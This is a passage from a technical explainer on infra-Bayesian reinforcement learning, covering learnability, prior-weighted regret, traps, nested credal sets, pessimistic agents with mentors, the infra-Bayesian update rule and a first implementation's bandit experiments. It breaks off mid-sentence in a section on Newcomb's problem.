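Kosoy proved a more general theorem for infra-POMDPs, the hypotheses in which nature chooses the next hidden state from a credal set. Any class of them is learnable if each has finitely many states and is communicating. An infra-POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever nature does within the credal sets. The agent can then try a policy that suits one hypothesis and, if the results are disappointing, return and try another. A detour of a given length takes up a smaller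 share of a longer lifetime.

The condition rules out irreversible changes. A model of the Sumatran tigers in which the population can die out is not communicating, because no policy can bring the tigers back.

Communication between all states is sufficient for learning but not necessary, and requiring it also rules out some harmless hypotheses. In the game with a coin under one of two cups, the coin never moves, so no policy leads from one hidden state to the other, but a wrong first guess costs only a dollar. Under the rule about the even bits, nature may output only zeros, so no policy is certain to reach a state in which the last bit was a one, but the agent can't do any damage because its actions don't affect the bits.

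### Learning with a prior

The policies so far came from constructions specific to each theorem. A prior offers a general method. Let ζ give each hypothesis on a finite or infinite list a positive weight ζ(M), with the weights adding up to 1. The prior-weighted regret of a policy is

Reg_γ(π, ζ) = Σ ζ(M) · Reg_γ(π, M).

An infra-Bayes-optimal policy minimizes this sum. It also maximizes the weighted average of worst-case values, because the best achievable value under each hypothesis doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

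If the class is learnable at all, these optimal policies learn it. By assumption, some family of policies brings the regret against each hypothesis to zero. Its weighted regret goes to zero too. To bring the sum below ε, choose enough hypotheses from the start of the list that the remaining weights add up to less than ε/2. Regret never exceeds 1, so the rest of the list contributes less than ε/2, and for γ close enough to 1 the chosen hypotheses do as well. The optimal policy has a weighted regret at least as low. No term in the sum is negative, so

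Reg_γ(π, M) ≤ Reg_γ(π, ζ) / ζ(M),

and the right-hand side goes to zero for every M. *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* gives the corresponding result for ordinary environments. The particular weights don't affect whether the agent learns in the limit, provided none is zero, but they can make a large difference to how long it takes. Finding an optimal policy is usually computationally intractable, so the theorem is a guide to what is possible and not a practical algorithm.

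The published infra-Bayesian papers use no prior and focus on uniform bounds, which set the same upper limit on regret for every hypothesis in the class. In a forum exchange about prior-weighted regret, Kosoy explained that a uniform bound typically requires a limit on how complex the hypotheses can be.

A lock with a code of n binary digits illustrates why. Suppose each code corresponds to one hypothesis, and the agent earns nothing until it enters the right code and 1 in every round after that. The agent may need 2^n attempts. If n is at most 10, there are 2,046 possible codes, so 2,046 attempts are enough for every hypothesis in the class, which gives a uniform bound on regret. If codes can have any length, then for every lifetime there are codes that the agent won't find in time, so no uniform bound goes to zero. An agent that tries codes in order of length will still find any given code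 if it lives long enough.

Prior-weighted regret gives a non-uniform bound: the regret against M is at most the weighted regret multiplied by 1/ζ(M). If a hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, the factor is a million. In the lock example, there are 2^n codes of length n, so at least one has a weight of 2^(−n) or less. The number of attempts grows at the same rate as the factor, which shows that the factor is not just the result of a loose proof.

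Kosoy also mentioned an intermediate option, which uses a set of priors instead of one. The agent then minimises the highest prior-weighted regret across the set. If the set contains a single prior, this is ordinary prior-weighted regret, and if it contains all priors, it is the highest regret against any hypothesis.

### Traps

Some classes are not learnable by any method. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons, and its first press fixes its reward for every round. In the first environment, button A gives a reward of 1 per round and button B gives 0. In the second, the buttons are reversed. If the agent presses A with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these is at least ½ however many rounds there are, so the agent cannot learn the pair, even though each environment is learnable on its own. Infra-Bayesian classes can have the same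 problem, because an environment is a hypothesis whose credal sets each have one member.

Learning theorists call such an irreversible mistake a trap. An agent with a prior can still choose the button it considers more likely to lead to heaven, but that choice involves no learning. Optimism, in which the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis not yet ruled out, is harmful when there are traps. It works elsewhere because the agent can correct its error after a disappointing outcome, but in a trap it learns of the error too late to recover.

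Merging the two environments into one hypothesis makes the class learnable, but only because regret is now measured against a lower standard, the maximin value, instead of the best value in the true environment. Pressing a random button guarantees an expected reward of ½ in either environment. That is the maximin value, so a random press has no regret. If a third button gives a reward of 0.6 forever in both environments, the maximin policy is to press it, which avoids the gamble but doesn't teach the agent which button leads to heaven.

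Kosoy has pointed out that traps don't always prevent learning, because an agent can sometimes study a danger from a safe distance. One proposal, the "expanding safety envelope", labels certain actions in certain states as safe under each hypothesis. The agent experiments only with actions it already knows to be safe. The results may rule out some hypotheses and show that more actions are safe, so the agent can try those too. The agent may run out of safe experiments before it finds a good policy, and it can't start unless it already knows of a safe action.

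Another approach is to let the agent delegate any decision to an advisor. In this setting, the advisor knows the environment and the reward function, and the agent knows neither. Delegating lets the agent learn what to value while exploring safely. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a performance guarantee for this approach in general environments, under assumptions about the advisor.

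### Do results without traps matter?

The real world is full of traps, most obviously death. In a discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, one participant argued that the two-button example shows a fault in the standard, and that nobody should exclude either environment to save it. On this view, convergence to the best possible policy is a sensible demand for bounded optimisation problems, but an agent steering a civilisation should simply maximise expected utility. A defender of the agenda replied that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligence is effective, which requires some assumption about the world. One suggested assumption was that weak agents rarely cause irreversible damage and that each stronger agent inherits what the weaker ones learned. Evolution, for example, has run for billions of years without producing a gene that destroyed all life.

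This seems a reasonable explanation of why people survive long enough to learn, but it is less reassuring about a new kind of agent much more powerful than its predecessors. An alternative proposed in the same discussion is for an AI system to start by imitating people, or by staying close to a distribution of ordinary actions.

The objection came up about today's AI systems in a later forum thread on which safety research to prioritise. One suggestion there was to scale up infra-Bayesianism into an alternative to current AI. A commenter doubted that learning results for environments without traps had anything to do with building a safe agent from a large language model, and expected a competitive implementation to be a change to training that encourages caution. In that case, few of the theorems might carry over, and only a general pessimism about uncertainty would remain.

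Kosoy replied that the aim was not to make language-model agents safer, and that doing so was not usually a promising route to aligned AI. Kosoy argued that a theory of agents is needed before anyone can be confident about which approach to building aligned AI is best. This defends the theorems as part of an unfinished theory, but the technical objection remains, because Kosoy did not claim that theorems that assume no traps would protect an agent in a world with traps.

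The commenter agreed that the language-model route was unlikely to work but doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents soon. Kosoy compared the goal to computational complexity theory, which rigorously explains what makes problems hard even though many of its central conjectures remain unproved. The commenter accepted that description of the goal.

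## How wide to make each set so that the agent still acts

A wider credal set is more likely to contain the distributions that nature uses, but its worst member is usually worse, so it guarantees less. A set with a single member gives the highest guarantee but is almost certainly false in a complicated world, while the vacuous hypothesis, which allows every distribution, is always true but may guarantee nothing. If designers put all of an agent's uncertainty into one set, they have to choose between a guarantee that may not hold and an agent that may never try anything. They can avoid this choice by giving the agent several sets of different widths as separate hypotheses.

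### One set or two

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.4, and a risky action, which can give any reward from 0 to 1. Under hypothesis A, the risky action's expected reward is at least 0.7. Under hypothesis B, it can be anything from 0 to 1. A refines B, so B is true whenever A is.

Merging A and B into one set gives B, because B already allows every distribution that A allows. The risky action then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses the safe action, no matter how unlikely its designers thought the worst case was.

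Now suppose the agent keeps the hypotheses apart, with a prior weight of w on B and 1 − w on A. For a single choice, the weighted worst-case value of the risky action is 0.7(1 − w), since B contributes nothing. The agent takes the risky action if

0.7(1 − w) > 0.4,

that is, if w is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

For a single choice, weighting the sets has the same effect as using one set of intermediate width. Aryal and colleagues form a weighted mixture by taking one member from each set, averaging them with the prior weights, and collecting every average that can be made this way. If w is 0.3, every average gives the risky action an expected reward of at least 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A designer could have specified this directly as a single hypothesis with a minimum expected reward of 0.49. The two descriptions differ once the agent chooses repeatedly, because it can then learn from the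 results whether A fits.

### The same choice 10,000 times

Consider an agent that takes the risky action 100 times as a trial. It then keeps taking that action as long as the average reward from it is at least 0.4. Once the average is below 0.4, the agent plays safe for the rest of its 10,000 rounds.

Under B, nature can make all 100 trials pay nothing, so the agent loses 100 × 0.4 = 40 units of reward. Nature cannot increase this loss by letting the trials go well first, because the early gains offset the later losses, as they did with the farmer's barley. The regret against B is therefore at most 40.

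Under A, every risky play has an expected reward of at least 0.7, whatever happened before, so the chance that the average reward ever drops below 0.4 after 100 or more plays is less than one in ten million. The agent therefore almost certainly keeps taking the risky action, so its regret against A is practically zero. If it had always played safe, it would have missed 0.3 a round, or 3,000 in total.

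The weighted regret is about 40w for an agent that experiments and 3,000(1 − w) for one that always plays safe. Experimenting is better whenever w is below 3,000/3,040, or 98.7 per cent. A long-lived agent should therefore try the risky action even if it puts nearly all its weight on B, whereas with the merged set it would never have a reason to.

### The best true hypothesis sets the guarantee

The guarantee that Appel and Kosoy draw from their definition of regret, roughly the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses, follows in one step. Suppose a policy's regret over T rounds is at most R against every hypothesis in the class. Let θ be the actual environment and M any true hypothesis, with maximin value V(M). Regret against M is the largest shortfall in any environment consistent with M, and θ is one of these environments, so

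T · V(M) − E_θ[r₁ + … + r_T] ≤ R.

Dividing by T and rearranging gives a lower limit on the average reward in θ, namely V(M) − R/T. This holds for every true hypothesis at once, and therefore for the one with the highest maximin value:

average expected reward ≥ max over true M of V(M) − R/T.

In the example, R/T is about 40/10,000, or 0.004. The agent earns an average of at least 0.696 per round if A is true, and at least 0.396 if only B is true.

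A weaker true hypothesis adds another lower limit but doesn't change the highest one. B therefore doesn't lower the guarantee from A, whereas merging the two would have replaced 0.7 with 0.4. Extra hypotheses weaken the guarantee only by increasing R, which typically grows slowly with their number. But some pessimistic hypotheses make R grow in proportion to T, and then the inequality guarantees little.

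### Which pessimistic hypotheses can stop the agent

The vacuous hypothesis has no influence if it gives every action the same worst-case value. Suppose that under some hypothesis both the safe and the risky action may give a reward of 0. Its maximin value is 0 and every policy gets at least that much, so every policy has zero regret against it. The hypothesis therefore adds nothing to any policy's weighted regret, and the agent ranks its policies as if the hypothesis were absent, even if it has 99.9 per cent of the weight.

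B influences the agent because it combines ignorance about the risky action with knowledge about the safe one. If the reward function fixed the safe payment at 0.4 regardless of what the agent observed, B would be the vacuous hypothesis. A pessimistic hypothesis can keep the agent from taking a risk only if the hypothesis itself guarantees some reward for not taking it.

This helps answer a common objection to planning for the worst case. One reader of the original posts pointed out that, in the worst case, a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody plans on that basis. The reply was that the agent can learn a separate hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke, and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about things it cannot learn. Also, a risk that is the same whatever the agent does gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

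Hypotheses like B only delay action. The agent loses at most 40 in reward on the 100 trials, however long it lives, while the possible gain grows with every round. If B has a weight of 99.9 per cent, the trials are worthwhile once the agent has more than about 133,000 rounds ahead of it. The same reasoning holds for a longer penalty. If nature could also withhold all reward for 1,000 rounds after the last risky play, the agent could lose 440 instead of 40 and would need a longer life to justify the trials.

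A hypothesis can stop the agent from acting at all if it allows for traps, which are trials that do permanent harm. Under hypothesis D, the safe action pays 0.4 until the agent first takes the risky action. After that, nature may choose any rewards for both actions, forever. D is wider than B, so it is true whenever B is. But taking the risky action in the first round now risks losing 0.4T for a possible gain of 0.3T. The number of rounds, T, cancels out, so the threshold is the same as for a single choice, as the table shows.

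| Rounds in the agent's life | Weight on B below which experimenting beats always playing safe | The same for D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 43% |

As with the two buttons, no policy has low regret against both A and D. Every policy has regret of at least 0.17 per round against one or the other.

B and D show that a set can leave the results of an action completely open without stopping the agent, provided the agent can recover from a bad result. B allows any result from the risky action, but the safe action still yields 0.4 afterwards. D removes that guarantee. A designer who wants an agent to experiment therefore needs hypotheses under which it can recover. Leaving D out of the class does not remove a real trap, and if there is one, the hypotheses that rule it out are false and their guarantees don't apply.

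The loss from testing a hypothesis can also grow with the agent's lifetime. Matolcsi imagines a hypothesis under which a hot stove burns the agent a certain number of times and then turns things to gold. If that number is half the rounds in the agent's life, the agent can test the hypothesis only by touching the stove for half its life. A longer life doesn't reduce that fraction, because the number of burns grows in proportion. A hypothesis therefore may not refer to the agent's own lifetime or discount factor. A fixed number of burns, however large, would only cause a delay.

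### Nested sets

With only A and B in its class, the agent has no useful guarantee if the risky action's average reward is 0.6, because A is then false and B guarantees only 0.4. Given enough trials, an agent that abandoned the risky action whenever its observed average fell below 0.65 could have low regret against both hypotheses and still get 0.2 less per round than the risky action would give.

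The remedy is a family of nested sets, with one hypothesis for each floor 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Under each hypothesis, the risky action's expected reward is at least the floor, so each set contains all the sets with higher floors. If the expected reward never falls below 0.63, the hypotheses with floors up to 0.6 are true, and the best of them guarantees 0.6. The agent loses at most 0.1 per round because of the gaps between floors. Steps of 0.01 would reduce this maximum loss to 0.01 but require 101 hypotheses. Floors of 0.4 or less all guarantee 0.4, so a designer needs only one of them.

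A designer who considers every floor from 0 to 1 equally likely can easily calculate the benefit of a nested family. An agent with one wide set always takes the safe action and secures 0.4. An agent with one narrow set, whose floor is above 0.4, always takes the risky action. Its worst-case reward averages 0.5 over the possible floors, but is close to zero if the true floor is low. An agent with a finely spaced nested family secures the true floor or 0.4, whichever is higher. That averages 0.58, minus the reward lost while learning.

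Appel and Kosoy use extra width similarly, to handle infinite classes. Their estimator needs a finite list of hypotheses, so they choose finitely many such that every hypothesis in the class is close to one of them, then widen each chosen set slightly. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, the list still includes a slightly wider set that contains it and is therefore also true. This doesn't work in the corresponding proof for ordinary environments, because a single distribution close to the right one is still false.

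The learner can also set the width itself. The algorithm in Kosoy and Pathak starts with a narrow guess at the average outcomes that nature can produce, and chooses the action with the highest worst-case reward over that guess. It repeats the action for a block of rounds, and enlarges the guess only if the block's average outcome falls outside it. The algorithm is thus optimistic about how tightly the true hypothesis restricts nature, but assumes the worst about what nature does within those restrictions.

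This works because enlargements are rare. Each one increases the volume of the guess by at least a constant factor, so their number grows only with the logarithm of the block length. In every other block, the average outcome was inside the guess, so the agent earned at least about the worst-case reward it had planned for. In the two-action example, this learner would start with a high floor for the risky action, lower it after disappointing results, and switch to the safe action once the floor was below 0.4.

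Nested floors are harder to define for everything the agent does not model. Matolcsi considers a family of hypotheses under which the stove always burns and the agent loses at most x on average to unrelated events, for many values of x. These hypotheses are meant to preserve what the agent has learned about the stove even when it has more good luck than its other hypotheses explain. But it is hard to specify the period over which to average. A limit over any fixed period, such as 100 rounds, fails in an environment where good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life would have to include the discount factor, as the hypothesis about the golden stove does. Matolcsi sees no third option and concludes that the idea does not solve the problem by itself. The floors for the risky action avoid this difficulty only because they apply in every round.

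### Pessimism over every likely model

Some agents take the minimum over one large set. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, mention an early method that maximises the worst-case return in a Markov decision process. They also report that Gaskett (2003) found in experiments that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent takes the minimum over only the likely models.

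The agent has a countable list of world-models, each a complete environment, and Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is on the list. The agent gives each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the models with the highest weights until they hold more than a share β of the total weight. It then looks for the policy whose lowest expected discounted reward over these models is highest.

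Such an agent rarely explores, so it can ask a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, to choose an action for it. It is more likely to ask when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's own plan guarantees. It always asks when its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Suppose the agent gives 90 per cent of its weight to a model in which the risky action always gives a reward of 0.7, and 10 per cent to a model in which the first risky action ends all reward forever. If β is 95 per cent, the agent has to include both models, so the risky action has a worst-case value of zero and the agent does not take it. If β is 85 per cent, the first model is enough, and the agent takes the risky action. An agent that weights A and D separately would also take it, since 10 per cent is well below 3/7.

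The agent's caution gives it a guarantee that holds even in a world full of traps. Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as a catastrophe, and let μ be the true environment. Let μ_E be a model that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c_E. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so the agent must include μ_E if its weight is more than 1 − β. Any plan that immediately causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

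The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. If w(μ) is 10 per cent and μ_E starts with a hundredth of that, β must be 99.999 per cent to keep this probability below 1 per cent. If the mentor acts alone at first, for long enough to raise the weight of the true environment to nearly 1, about 99.99 per cent is enough. The designers don't have to define the catastrophe. They only need a list of models rich enough to include μ_E, which requires a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise E.

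The proof also shows how a single model can stop the agent. It works for any event E, so it prevents a first cure for a disease as effectively as a first disaster. The agent can't gather evidence against μ_E by doing other things, because μ_E agrees with the truth about all of them. Only the mentor can refute it, by causing E and showing that rewards continue. (Cohen and Hutter assume that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum.)

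With a mentor, the agent does act. Its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. In one example where it does better, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards 1 and ½, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. But as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take tends to zero. Any improvement then has to come from choosing better among the mentor's actions. Cohen and Hutter prove no regret bound, because traps make one impossible in environments this general.

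In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting. It was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. Kosoy thinks Cohen and Hutter's approach and infra-Bayesianism address different problems. Cohen and Hutter use pessimism to avoid traps and assume that the true environment is one of those the agent considers. Infra-Bayesianism drops that assumption and mostly doesn't address traps. Kosoy thought it might be possible to combine the two approaches, since both choose actions by their worst case.

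Cohen's later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, describes a version in which an adversary chooses the world-model that gives the agent the lowest rewards, among those that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Cohen acknowledges that the agent can't act if the adversary finds a plausible way for every action to end badly. One remedy is to add training data in which particular actions turn out well. Another is to make harmful models more complicated, so that less pessimism is enough.

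Cohen's most promising suggestion is to be pessimistic only about selected questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but use ordinary probabilities for far-fetched possibilities, such as God hating people who take ferries on Tuesdays. In infra-Bayesian terms, its credal set would be wide on the first question and narrow on the second. Cohen adds that an agent too pessimistic to act would at least fail gracefully. That is reasonable where doing nothing is safe, but not in an emergency that requires an untried action.

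## Updating on observations, and a first working agent

The policies in the previous sections specify in advance what the agent will do after every possible history. An agent with such a policy never needs to revise its beliefs. Most agents can't plan that far ahead, so they make an observation, update their beliefs and then work out the next action. A Bayesian agent loses nothing by this, because if its best plan is to take a certain action after a certain observation, that action still looks best once it has made the observation and applied Bayes' rule. Economists call this dynamic consistency. Applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a credal set doesn't make an agent dynamically consistent.

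### A plan that the agent abandons

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows the problem with a bet based on another of Ellsberg's urns. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. The agent believes that between 30 and 50 are red. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $1. If not, the agent bets on black or red and gets $1 if the bet is correct.

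A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow. Whatever the mix, 80 of the 120 balls are red or yellow, so before the draw this plan is worth 67 cents. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow. In the worst case, 50 balls are red and 30 are yellow, so this plan wins with 70 balls and is worth 58 cents. The agent therefore plans to bet on red.

Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution. With 30 red balls in the urn, the probability of red is 30/70. With 50 red balls, the probability of black is 40/90. In the worst case, betting on red is now worth 43 cents and betting on black is worth 44 cents, so the agent switches to black, even though its plan already allowed for this observation. An agent that foresaw the switch would pay up to 8 cents before the draw to have someone hold it to its plan.

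The agent switches because a shortage of red balls was harmless at the start. Fewer red balls meant more yellow ones, which paid just as well. After the update, the agent still guards against a shortage of red balls but no longer counts the payoff from the extra yellow ones.

In a second version of the bet, a yellow ball pays nothing. The best plan is then to bet on black, which wins with 40 balls, while red may win with only 30. But once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the two versions look the same, because the possible balls and the available bets are the same. A rule that depends only on the agent's beliefs and what it has observed must therefore select the same bet in both.

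Such a rule could avoid a reversal by giving black and red equal probability, which makes either bet acceptable. Hanany and Klibanoff exclude this solution by adding a third option, which pays about 53 cents whether the ball is black or red. This option is not the best plan in either version, but an agent that gave each colour a probability of one half would prefer it to a bet worth 50 cents. The updated beliefs must therefore depend on the whole choice problem, including what a yellow ball would have paid.

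Hanany and Klibanoff's own solution applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions. In the first version without the third option, the agent can keep the distributions with at least 40 red balls, and in the second it can keep those with at most 40. It then sticks to its plan in both versions.

### Keeping the value of what did not happen

The infra-Bayesian rule keeps every distribution but attaches two numbers to each. adamShimi explains these numbers as ways to address two faults of updating each distribution separately. First, separate updating discards information about likelihood. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 50 per cent and another gave it 1 per cent, both stay in the set and are treated equally. Second, separate updating leads to the dynamic inconsistency that the urn illustrates.

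An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant, and neither number is negative. If f gives the reward for each history, the value of the a-measure is

λE_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution Ψ is a set of a-measures, and its value is the lowest that its members give, or more exactly their greatest lower bound:

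E_Ψ[f] = inf over (λμ, b) in Ψ of (λE_μ[f] + b).

The full definition also requires, among other conditions, that the set be closed, convex, and normalised so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

Let L be 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others, and let g be the reward on the histories that the observation has excluded. The first step of the update is

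(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The measure μL drops the histories that are no longer possible and keeps the original probabilities of the rest without rescaling them. The agent adds the expected reward from the excluded histories to b. In the second step, the agent normalises the result by subtracting E_Ψ[0] from every constant b and then dividing both parts of every a-measure by E_Ψ[1] − E_Ψ[0], where both expectations are computed after the first step.

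The table shows the first step for the bet in which yellow pays $1. It covers only the two extreme mixes, since the others are averages of these two. Amounts are in 120ths of a dollar.

| Red balls in the urn | Measure of black | Measure of red | Constant b | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 80 |
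| Worst case | | | | 70 | 80 |

The worst cases are the same as before the draw, so the agent still bets on red. Normalising subtracts 30 and divides by 90, which turns the two values into 44 and 56 cents but can't change their order. With the scale factors but no constants, black would have a worst-case value of 40 and red one of 30, and the agent would switch to black. In the second version of the bet, yellow pays nothing, so the constants are zero and the agent correctly stays with black. It also turns down the 53-cent option in both versions.

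Under each distribution, the expected reward from the remaining histories plus that from the excluded ones equals the expected reward of the complete plan. The agent therefore compares the same numbers after an observation as before, so its plan still holds.

If the set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The constant is then the same for every action, normalising removes it, and dividing by the probability of the observation gives the usual conditional expectation. The utility on the excluded branches therefore matters only in a larger set, where the constants differ between members and so affect which member is the worst.

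### The price of consistency

Because the update rule uses g, the agent's updated beliefs depend on its goals. In the two versions of the urn bet, the same initial beliefs and the same observation lead to different updated beliefs. If someone changed the agent's reward function after an update, the agent would have to return to its original beliefs and update on its history again.

The agent also has to know what it would have earned in branches that never happened, which depends on what it would have done there. As adamShimi notes, the rule doesn't provide a way to calculate this. Setting g to zero makes the mathematics simplest, but the agent then stops caring about the excluded branches and would switch to black in the first version of the bet. An older rule from economics keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. Here it would keep only the case of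 50 red balls, so the agent would bet on red in both versions and reverse its plan in the second. The infra-Bayesian rule gives the same values as this older rule if g is always the highest possible reward.

Another drawback is instability. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022) works through an update on a concrete infradistribution and finds that it can become extremely sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about things that its earlier observations made unlikely.

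Some readers doubted that consistency was worth having. One of them modified an example from the original posts in which a fair coin is tossed and the agent, having seen it, says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, the agent earns 1 if it names the side showing and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns ½ whenever the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads". The best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees ½ on average, whereas naming the correct side guarantees only 0.3. Once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing, but the infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails". The reader asked why the agent should stick to the plan it chose before the toss.

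Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule. Regret bounds evaluate a policy by the agent's initial beliefs, so an algorithm designed to satisfy them should remain consistent with those beliefs. This is a good reason for a designer who wants the guarantee, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about the rewards still available. Kosoy also said that an equivalent update rule appears in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, and that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule. For example, the simple strategy that learns every class of infra-bandits never updates an infradistribution.

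### Weighted mixtures and unweighted unions

Weighted mixtures and unweighted unions, the two ways of combining credal sets, also work for infradistributions. A mixture averages one a-measure from each set, so its value is the weighted average of the sets' values. The value of a union is the lowest value among the sets.

The two respond differently to observations. Updating a weighted mixture gives the same result as updating each component and then adjusting the weights, much as in Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies each weight by

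E_Ψ[1 on L, g elsewhere] − E_Ψ[0 on L, g elsewhere]

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a single distribution this factor is the probability of the observation. In general it measures how much is still at stake under the hypothesis after the observation. In the urn it is 90/120 if yellow pays $1 and 70/120 if yellow pays nothing. A hypothesis under which the agent's reward no longer depends on anything that can still happen has a factor of zero, so it drops out.

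Because a union has no weights to adjust, an observation can affect it only through the scale factors and constants of its members. A member that made the observation very unlikely gets a small scale factor, so its value hardly depends on what the agent does next. If its constant is high, that member also stops being the worst case.

### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent based on these definitions and described it in a paper for a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but their program stores only the corners. It can leave out any a-measure that is an average of others, and any that is always worth at least as much as some other one, because neither kind can lower the minimum. The first step of the update is linear, so it turns averages into averages and creates no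 new corners, and the program only has to update the ones it has stored.

The number of corners depends on how the agent combines its beliefs. A union of two sets with 10 corners each has at most 20, but a weighted mixture can have 100, one for each pair of corners.

For slot machines that either pay out or don't, the program counts the agent's plays and wins on each machine. It represents each a-measure by a weighted list of possible winning probabilities. In every round, it calculates the worst-case value of each policy in a finite list, which can include randomised policies. It then draws an action from the best policy and updates the agent's beliefs with the result.

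As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses and weights that an ordinary Bayesian agent used. In four tests with two slot machines each, the two agents' results were identical.

The next experiment used the two machines whose odds change every round, within 30 to 70 per cent for the first and 40 to 80 per cent for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine and averages at least 0.4 per round. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme combination of odds. Regret here means the shortfall from the better machine in the true environment, which is a stricter standard than the maximin value. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is at most 0.3 per round, when the odds are 70 and 40 per cent. A Bayesian agent that has settled on the first machine has a regret of up to 0.5 per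 round, when the odds are 30 and 80 per cent.

The difference comes entirely from the choice of prior. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted odds would also play the second machine. They add that the experiment doesn't demonstrate learning by either agent.

### The trap experiment

A further experiment does involve learning. One machine pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the machines differ only in these odds. In a risky world, the agent also has a small chance of losing 1,000 each time it plays the better machine.

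The infra-Bayesian agent uses both kinds of combination, with a weighted mixture over which machine is better and an unweighted union of the safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agents instead put a prior probability on the risky world. The greedy ones choose the action with the highest expected reward. The others use Thompson sampling: they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. Regret is again relative to the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

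| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
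| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each play of the trapped machine. Each such play then has an expected loss of 10 from catastrophes and gains 0.4 in ordinary reward, for a regret of 9.6. A median of 9.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent typically played the trapped machine once. The greedy Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically played it more than 60 times, presumably because it could learn of the trap only from a catastrophe.

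In safe worlds, each choice of the worse machine adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose it in 99 of 100 rounds. The agent learned which machine gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because in the worst case that machine was the trap. Since the union puts no weight on the safe world, the agent has no reason to risk the better machine to find out whether the trap exists.

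The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. It outperformed agents that gave the risky world a probability of 1 per cent when the true figure was 99 per cent. A prior much less accurate than the right one would also have protected those agents. If w is the probability of the risky world, the better machine has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10w per round and the other has 0.3, so a greedy agent that knows which machine is better avoids it whenever w is above 4 per cent. The experiment supports using a union when designers can't give even a rough probability for a disaster, but it also shows how much reward they give up by doing so if the disaster is rare.

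### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise the closed box is empty. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes, because its choice can't affect what is already inside. Under evidential decision theory, it should take only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the box contains the $1 million.

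Aryal and colleagues use prizes of $1 and $10. Their predictor knows the probability p with which the agent's policy takes only the closed box, and has an accuracy α between 50 and 100 per cent. It fills the box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward of the policy is therefore

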